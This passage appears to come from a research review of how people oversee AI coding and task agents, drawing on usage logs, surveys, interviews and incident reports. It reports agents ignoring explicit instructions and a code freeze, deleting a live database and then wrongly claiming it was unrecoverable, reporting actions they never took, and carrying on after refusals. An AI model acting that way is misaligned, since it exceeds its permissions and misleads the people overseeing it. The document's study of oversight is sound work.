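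Skill loss could become more serious with agents than it was in the plants Bainbridge studied. She worried that automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. A clerk who has calculated refunds for years may see at once that 84.00 is too high, but one who has only ever approved an agent's refunds may not. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with an agent may never develop the knowledge they need to oversee it.

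Time pressure is easier to avoid. A descending aircraft can't stop while its crew works out what the computer has done, but most refunds can wait a few hours. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and an agent can follow the same rule by holding a payment until someone has had time to check it.

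## Usage records from deployed agents

Companies that sell agents can observe how people use and supervise agents in their own work for months, far longer than any experiment with agents has lasted. However, usage logs record approvals, refusals and interruptions but usually not whether an action was wrong, so the detection rate is nearly always missing.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

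Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approval, which removes permission prompts, in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

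Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. In Billings's terms, they move from management by consent to management by exception. New users can reject an action when prompted, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent, while users who auto-approve can stop an action only by interrupting.

That change would raise the interruption rate even if nobody became more watchful, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise. For it to do so, users would have to interrupt about 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the others, assuming that sessions in both modes had the same number of turns and each mode's interruption rate stayed constant. A gap that wide seems unlikely. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, or because their turns are longer. If the average turn grew from 5 actions to 20 while the share of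 turns interrupted rose from 5% to 9%, interruptions per 100 actions would fall from 1 to 0.45.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to make public. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They pushed back far more often after the agent had finished, correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after about 46% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that Claude Code asked questions more often than people interrupted it, so it is unclear how much an agent's own questions add to oversight.

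Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, the interface other companies use to build agents on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons. In a separate manual validation, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved but sometimes saw involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. Some customers may review the work later, outside the data Anthropic can see.

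Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as involving a human, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to recognize. The 0.8% figure depends heavily on the mix of work. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and sampling by call gives more weight to agents that make many small edits.

### Approval, rejection and bypass rates

According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. One possible explanation is that users approve prompts out of habit. In an engineering post, Anthropic writes that users pay less attention to each approval as they see more of them. Cursor says the same of its own users and adds that the problem gets worse when engineers switch between prompts from several agents. The 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's tester study also supports this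 explanation.

But the 97% approval rate would be almost the same if every user were careful. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones for other reasons, users who catch every harmful command approve 96.9% of commands, and users who catch none approve 97.0%. Boredom can't explain the similar approval rates of automated reviewers, which are about 96% for Cursor's classifier and 99% for Codex's. These tools review different requests than people do, but their rates make it plausible that most of what people approve is safe.

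Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93% in March. The rise to 97% could mean that users were approving more out of habit, that the agent had improved, or that the group still answering prompts had changed once auto mode was available.

Users may reject plans more often than commands because they express preferences when reviewing a plan, such as which library to use or which feature to build first. Rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for another draft, whereas refusing a command delays work already under way. If users eventually approve every plan, a 39% rejection rate means about 1.6 drafts per approved plan, which is unremarkable for collaborative work. The rate doesn't measure what share of the flawed plans users recognized.

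Approval rates also leave out every action that never produced a prompt. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode and that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

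Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users with such broad permissions could be 48% or about 24%. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority inside OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with "python". One employee's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its safeguards off.

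These choices are better evidence against frequent prompts than the 97% approval rate. People who approve a safe command may have read it carefully, but turning off the prompt removes their chance to catch an error at that step. Bypassing prompts can still be sensible on a disposable machine with no access to anything valuable, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions ran on one.

Automated review reduces the number of interruptions. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats in Cursor's Auto-review mode contain at least one interruption, and that some enterprise customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Because a chat can contain many actions, the reduction is larger than a drop from 40% to 7%. If each action had an independent 40% chance of being blocked, more than 99% of chats with ten actions would contain a block. But the 7% covers Cursor's users worldwide,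 while the 40% comes from selected customers who may have had unusually strict rules.

Cursor also found that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These figures measure how much a gate interrupts people, so a gate that let everything through would get the best score.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's August announcement also compares the harm under manual approval and under auto mode. The data came from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ranged from 0, for a reversible local change, to 10, for irreversible harm to the whole company. Damage such as deleting rows from a live database scored 7.

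At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the tester study, this comparison covers real work, where mistakes could harm the users.

The difference could arise even if auto mode prevents no harm, because both percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each kind, ten in each group contain serious harm, and the systems flag all 20. If they also flag 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode sessions, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions contain serious harm, even though the true rates are equal. Auto mode sessions can run longer and include more actions,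 which might lead to more false flags.

The users also differed, because auto mode was optional at the time and those who used it had chosen it or had employers who did. They may have been more experienced or given the agent clearer instructions, which would make auto mode look better than it is. They may also have attempted riskier work, in which case the comparison understates its benefit.

Some of the harmful actions under manual approval may have run without a prompt. In Manual mode, a broad rule allowing Python lets a destructive script run without anyone seeing it, but auto mode ignores such rules. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the harmful actions a person approved. If most ran under broad rules, auto mode would still be better at preventing them, but the comparison would be weak evidence of how well people read prompts.

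Another problem is that the grading model and auto mode's classifier could miss the same harm if both misread an instruction. The grading model checked for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and the classifier also blocks actions mainly based on authorization. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or a margin of error. A stronger test would have assigned the new default to randomly chosen accounts first, then counted serious harm across all their sessions, whether flagged or not.

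### Twice as many pull requests, no more reverts

Records from finished work can include errors that users didn't notice during a session. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

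| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. These figures imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely and found nothing to add.

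Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. If human reviewers had been stopping many bad changes, that share should have risen with less human review, so the fall is some evidence that the company could manage with less of it. But automated review spread over the same period, the agents may have improved, and people may have kept reviewing the riskiest changes. Because they can't separate these explanations, He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

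The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays the same. At 2%, 1,000 pull requests include 20 reverts and 3,100 include 62. The number matters because customers experience each failure, however many other changes succeed.

Counting reverts misses many errors because developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. If an agent's code produced refunds of 84.00 instead of 8.40, a programmer would probably correct the calculation without reverting the change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6-fold compared with 1.8-fold), though they may have fixed older faults. In a more direct check, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues call that check coarse because they couldn't see which files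 the fixes touched.

Someone must also notice a fault before anyone can revert or fix it. Security flaws can remain unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause an identifiable failure. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on code before and after each change. Where agents had written at least 99% of the code, changes introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 where people and agents wrote it together and 0.12 where people wrote it all. The types of project may have differed, and scanners raise false alarms. Even so, revert counts would not have shown most of this difference unless somebody found the flaws and undid the changes.

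Review has declined less uniformly in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects from 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before the study detected any AI use, to below 30%. Their rate was already low at the start, so part of the difference comes from who these developers are. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI received no explicit review before they were closed.

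### Approvals that agents submit

Even the number of human approvals in a log can be wrong. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) analyzed 12 weeks of work at Bashi AI, a financial technology startup whose rules required someone other than the author to approve each change. Excluding those by automated update tools, all 263 merges into the main branch after October 3 met that requirement. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

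Manji, the technical lead, says that some of these approvals conveyed his own decision and that he left others to agents he had told to look for faults. GitHub, the code-hosting service, stored the same kind of record for both, and the company kept no note of which was which. An auditor could therefore confirm that the right account had approved the right version, but not whether a person had read it.

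Giving agents their own accounts would help, but a person can also pass along an agent's recommendation without reading it. One of the company's two other engineers also relied on review agents but checked their findings before deciding. That division of work could be a real check, but the approval record alone wouldn't show whether the engineer had checked the findings or approved without checking them.

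### Whether to require approval of every action

Anthropic's February study found that experienced users stop approving each action but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic argues that these users are still supervising, and that a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants requirements to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

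The bypass figures strengthen the practical side of this argument, since users turn off prompts they find intolerable. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were leading its engineers to bypass all the checks. Banning bypass modes by law wouldn't make people read the prompts.

However, an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that a person caught an error, and many interruptions have nothing to do with stopping a harmful action. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

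Approval and interruption rates do not measure how many harmful actions people missed. Baumann and colleagues found that sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code introduced about three times as many potential vulnerabilities per line as sessions in which it shared the work, yet people pushed back at similar rates in both.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out problems that developers overlooked. The study used a language model to find 16,118 problems in 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, and counted a problem only if the developer had objected to it. The conversation showed a resolution for only about 9% of these problems, and 91% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the user. Without the overlooked problems, the data can't show what share of all problems developers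 caught.

Anthropic interprets both increases and decreases in these counts favorably. It treats more frequent interruptions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, and Anthropic presents that decrease as progress too. Both interpretations may be right, but neither count shows whether supervision was working.

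The argument is also weaker outside programming. Anthropic points out that developers can test code before releasing it, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. A programmer who lets the agent continue can often rely on later tests, but a clerk watching an agent issue refunds has no similar check unless the company builds one.

These records therefore give legislators little reason to require approval of every action or to assume that monitoring would catch more. They are also not evidence against requiring approval only for irreversible actions. With the mix of work in Anthropic's API sample, that rule would produce about eight prompts per 1,000 actions. For the refund agent, it would still produce 80 prompts in a single task unless the clerk could approve the payments and emails in batches.

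## Surveys, interviews and incident reports

Usage logs show which button a person pressed, but not what they read beforehand or why they made that choice. Researchers can ask about both in surveys and interviews. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so their admissions of carelessness are usually better evidence than their claims to have been careful.

### Developers who check the code but not the command

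Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these 105 developers, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Such a developer might read every changed line before merging it, but barely look at a command before approving it. That command could delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

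Among developers who reviewed code less carefully, the figure was 67%, and the difference could easily be chance. How someone reviews code is therefore of little use in predicting how they answer prompts. People who inspect diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code) were a partial exception. They were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

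The 61% counts developers who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lower for any single type, ranging from 21% (reading passwords and other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or connected tools). The habit was also concentrated in some developers. If every developer had an independent 21% chance of the habit for each type, 81% would have it for at least one, but only 64% of the whole sample did. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be sensible, so Wu and colleagues treat these answers as reports of a habit, not as mistakes.

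Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. Perhaps these developers watch the agent's work instead of reading its approval prompts, or those who approve freely run into more incidents. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

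Developers mostly intervened because the agent had misread the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command, the situation permission prompts are mainly for. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained about 2%.

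Agents had reduced the workload of 83% of respondents, but 63% found at least five of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% seeing what the agent does and why, 34% setting limits on it, and 19% being able to undo its mistakes. More frequent approval requests would not provide most of these things.

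The sample consists of volunteers, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific, and nearly two-thirds live in the United States. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions and discarded 251 of the rest because the respondents finished suspiciously fast. The main results were in the same direction for both recruitment channels. The survey didn't ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings, so some respondents may have been describing prompts they rarely see.

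### How people decide on a permission request

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. Yet 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions, perhaps because some people count a look at the file name as close attention.

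One in three said they had become less careful over time, and interviewees gave different reasons. One had noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring", which sounds more like learning than tiredness. Another, with three hours left to deliver work, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Someone else complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool. Sending fewer prompts would help the person frustrated by the clicking, but probably not the one with the deadline.

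Respondents said they adjust their attention to the risk. About three-quarters look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% look harder at unexpected requests. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. That is reasonable for most files, but read-only access can still expose a password, and nobody can undo a leak. Most respondents (61.7%) would refuse access to sensitive data outright, but they can only do this if they can tell from the prompt that the folder contains some.

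Refusing a request can also be ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. In the refund task, refusing a payment of 84.00 could mean that the amount is wrong or that the customer should get nothing.

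These respondents were also volunteers, recruited through the researchers' contacts, social media and Reddit. They chose from a list of answers that the researchers drew up from the interviews, so the percentages show which habits people recognize in themselves, not how often they act on them.

### Treating the plan as an account of the work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 and identified four forms of oversight:

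- A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing commands it may never run.
- Co-planning means working out the approach with the agent, often by breaking the task into small pieces or writing part of the solution for it.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent and stopping it if necessary.
- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the finished work.

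The developers talked most about reviewing agents' work afterwards and rarely monitored agents in real time. By contrast, 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The interviewed developers mostly delegated small tasks that finished quickly, so they had less reason to watch. Those who intervened found it hard to redirect the agent, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

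To save time in post hoc review, several developers assumed the agent had followed the plan. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that what the agent did in between didn't matter. This makes the review of the finished work depend on the earlier approval, so developers have no second chance to notice an error. The shortcut appeals to them because they helped write the plan and understand it, while the code is long and unfamiliar.

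Other developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summaries. Some trusted the agent most in areas they knew least. One shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, which would count as careful review in most surveys, and decided that the lines "looked legit".

Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews show that some people who know the tools well take these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are or how many errors they let through.

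### A biology laboratory and students new to agents

Samir Passi, one of the researchers behind those interviews, also studied agents outside commercial software development. For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do its routine analyses. In one task, the agent had data on fruit flies that the lab had filmed while a small light turned on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group.

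The agent produced a tidy file with numbers inside the range the lab had set for a correct answer. When the scientists reviewed its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but a less typical fly would have given a wrong result.

The only human step that caught the problem was a review of the agent's working, after a check of the final numbers had passed. A permission prompt would probably have shown an ordinary request to run an analysis script, and a plan could have listed the correct steps even if the agent later skipped one. However, the lab had an unusually good reason to review the working, because the exercise was meant to evaluate agents.

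Some errors are hard to see even when a reviewer checks the agent's intermediate steps. The same lab has agents label when a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. One programming language the lab uses counts video frames from zero and another counts from one. If the agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one frame. The lead researcher checks a graph to see that the left and right legs alternate, but a graph with shifted labels can still look plausible.

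Passi and Singh also point to the effort of reading an agent's record. In an earlier study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question. The 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The fieldwork shows what a reviewer would have to notice, but it includes no counts of errors caught or missed.

People with little experience of agents have strong views about when an agent should check with them. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. One task was to write and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent it without showing a preview. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to check with them before acting on each task. The email task averaged 4.65 out of 5, and the other four averaged between 2.40 and 2.85.

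The task with the highest stakes, choosing which version of an assignment to submit, got the lowest score. In that task the agent only named a file, which the student could check before acting. This suggests that the students cared less about a task's importance than about whether the agent's action was final and visible to someone else. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the study can't isolate the cause.

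All 20 students said the riskiest part of the email task was that the agent didn't ask for confirmation, though many thought the email was good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for this reaction, in which the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had asked permission before acting. One student had told the agent to send the email and still expected it to stop before sending.

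The students' preference is a good reason to offer a preview, but it isn't evidence that they would catch errors in one. In Biro and colleagues' study, physicians saw every draft before sending it and still missed most of the faulty ones.

### What 290 reports of file damage show

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults. Harm had occurred in 158 cases, 49 reports demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

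The researchers concluded that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user's settings had approved the action automatically, for example in a "YOLO mode" that runs everything without asking, so there was no prompt for the user to overlook. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. These figures total 111, so six reports involved both problems and 25 involved only an uninformative prompt.

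The uninformative prompts displayed a command but not its effect on files. One was a request to run "python3 setup.py" that didn't show what was in the script. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a long line of code that checked for the file, changed it and searched the result. The user approved it and chose not to be asked again about that editing command.

The researchers' categories don't include approving a clear prompt without reading it. This may still happen and go unreported, since a person who clicked "yes" out of habit has little reason to say so in a public complaint about the software, and may not remember doing it.

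The reports contain more information about whether the damage could be undone. Where the outcome was known, users could easily recover the files in 31% of cases and recovered them with considerable effort in 29%. In the other 40%, some or all of the data was permanently lost. In 68% of cases where the agent's response was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so its messages were a poor guide to the damage. Most users (83%) noticed the damage at once, but this must be an overestimate for agent damage in general, because people can't report damage they never discover.

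Zhong and colleagues use these findings to argue for a new kind of filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them.

### Complaints about delegated work

File damage is only a small part of what users complain about. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They left out simple failures of ability, such as not solving a coding problem. The search found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. Five of these are especially relevant to the placement of the human step. The last column is an inference from what a person can see at each point:

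| Failure | Share of reported failures | Where a person could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | While watching the agent |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% | At a prompt if the forbidden action triggers one, otherwise in the log or finished work |
| Departing from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% | When comparing the log or finished work with the plan |
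| Reporting actions it never took | 10.3% | When comparing the summary with the log |
| Taking a consequential action without asking | 4.2% | At a permission prompt, if the software enforces one |

Approval before each action would do little to prevent most of these problems. For example, an agent that falsely reports updating a file never asks for permission to update it. Complaints about agents that ask for approval too often were rare (1.2%), but people who can switch off approval prompts have less reason to complain about them.

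The shares measure how often people post about each kind of failure, not how often it happens. To check the difference, Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of the failures and asked which ones they had encountered. The ranking on Reddit was almost uncorrelated with the ranking in users' experience (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Agents giving in to the user despite contrary evidence accounted for 1.4% of the Reddit failures, but 15 of the 17 people asked about this had experienced it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the individual figures are rough.

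Participants also rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. If they are right, public complaints overrepresent milder problems, as would a company's list of errors that its staff had spotted.

### Replit's deleted database

Jason Lemkin, who founded the business software community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. The application used a database of business contacts. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) describes screenshots he posted that refer to a further instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

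Lemkin then declared a freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. On July 18 he posted that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" and had now deleted the live database (post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*). The lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Dhaka Stream and wrote, "Unacceptable and should never be possible."

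The agent wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and Masad said that backups existed. Replit recovered the data.

Lemkin had asked for human approval before every change, in principle the strictest arrangement possible. But this requirement existed only as text in a conversation, and the software let the agent change the live database without his approval. Lemkin never received a request he could refuse, so the case is not an example of someone approving a bad action by habit.

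A permission prompt enforced by the software would have had a good chance of preventing the loss if it had made clear that the command would delete live data. Any such request during a freeze is unexpected, and most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they examine unexpected requests more closely. A plan preview would probably not have helped, since Lemkin had already made his wishes clear and the agent didn't follow them. The most reliable protection would have been a separate test copy of the database, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Geeks Around Globe reports that Replit introduced this separation afterwards.

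Undoing the deletion worked in the end, but Lemkin nearly missed that option by relying on the agent for information about recovery. The agent also produced text saying that it had "panicked". Passi and Singh warn that an agent's explanation of its own behavior can be coherent but wrong, so this text doesn't establish what caused the deletion.

### A deletion setting left off

In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, the human decision did take effect. A Cursor user wanted the agent to remove some duplicate files, but a protection setting prevented it from deleting anything, so the user turned the setting off. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

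The user's decision made sense for the duplicates, but it also covered deletions they hadn't seen or imagined. A permission that expired at the end of the cleanup would have restored the protection. Asking about each file might not have been much better, because the user would have faced a long series of similar requests, each for one plausible-looking file. A single list of everything the agent intended to delete would have made the mistake much easier to see, because it would have included most of the project.

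### The errors that nobody reports

Incident reports can show how a human step failed, but they can't show how often people catch harmful actions. Someone who refuses a bad command usually carries on working without reporting it, so public reports rarely include the harmful actions that people stopped. They also leave out many that got through, because the people affected often don't notice the damage or don't write about it.

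The 25 reports in which an uninformative prompt was the only problem with user review can't establish how often people catch harmful actions when shown such prompts, because the reports don't count the harmful actions people refused. Assuming for simplicity that each report describes one harmful action that a person approved, the detection rate would be 50% if people facing similar prompts refused 25 other harmful actions, and 99% if they refused 2,475.

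Zhong and colleagues found 80 reports involving automatic approval and 31 involving uninformative prompts. Comparing how dangerous the two are would require knowing how many actions agents took under each arrangement and how risky those actions were.

The surveys suggest that people prevent some harm. About a third of Wu and colleagues' respondents had stepped in because an agent was about to run a risky command, though the survey didn't measure how often this happened or whether the command would have done damage. A company could find out by auditing refused actions as well as approved ones, but only 20% of the developers in that survey said they log or audit what their agents do.

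## Tested ways to keep approvers attentive

A company can learn from an audit that its reviewers miss errors, but it then needs a way to help them catch more. Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly on doctors, phone users and students searching for letters on a screen. Only a few of the tests involved AI agents.

### Asking less often

Tiering sorts requests by severity so that only the serious ones interrupt people. Hospitals use it for drug-interaction alerts. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiering and 34% at the one without it. But the 100% is mostly because clinicians had no choice, since the tiered software didn't let them continue until they removed one of the drugs.

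A "severe" label alone can achieve much less. At the hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. Some were false alarms, partly because the software did not account for details such as a patient's heart-rhythm measurements. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers clinics that had screened out many unimportant alerts. Clinicians accepted 40% of the remaining alerts, and 68.2% of a sample of overrides were appropriate. If every accepted alert was valid and the sample was typical, they heeded about two-thirds of the valid alerts, but the sample may not be typical because it came from the clinicians who overrode most often.

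Microsoft, which sells agents, told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). But someone has to decide which actions those are, and reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions for Turan agreed only moderately on which were risky (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

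Users can also reduce the number of prompts by clicking "always allow". Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that each such click expands the agent's permissions, and that products have no systematic way to narrow them again. Yan ran the most direct test with people supervising an agent and found that cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not raise detection.

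### Changing how a warning looks

A polymorphic warning looks different each time it appears, so that people are less likely to treat it as something they have already seen. Brain-scanning studies by Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that attention declined less with varied warnings than with identical ones. In their three-week experiment with phone apps, people who saw varied warnings also kept heeding them at a higher rate. This is good evidence because it measures what people did over time.

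Varying the design takes little effort, but it helps only with habituation. If every prompt changes color, harmful commands stand out no more than harmless ones. The app experiment involved far fewer warnings than a busy coding session does. No one appears to have tested varied permission prompts for agents.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that people must think before accepting a machine's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited for the suggestion, or saw it only if they asked. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

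| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of wrong suggestions that people corrected, but people who never saw a suggestion still did much better on the same questions. Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so people must have done worse with it when the AI was right. Judging by the averages, they chose the right ingredient in those cases about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. The three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works best. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

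Later tests with language models are less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people answered a question and then saw a model's advice with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer implied but not stated. These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the model.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a plan preview. In it, 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had an error, such as a missing step, which the draft repeated. Before giving feedback, one group answered short quizzes about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

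The results for the assumption quiz are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that it "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who took the quiz accepted significantly less faulty work than those who got the what-if questions, but no group differed significantly from the one with no questions. In an adjusted analysis, the quiz group had lower odds of an accurate judgment than the group with no questions (odds ratio 0.45). Participants rated the two exercises together as the most helpful, although the combination didn't significantly improve their judgments.

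### Planting known errors

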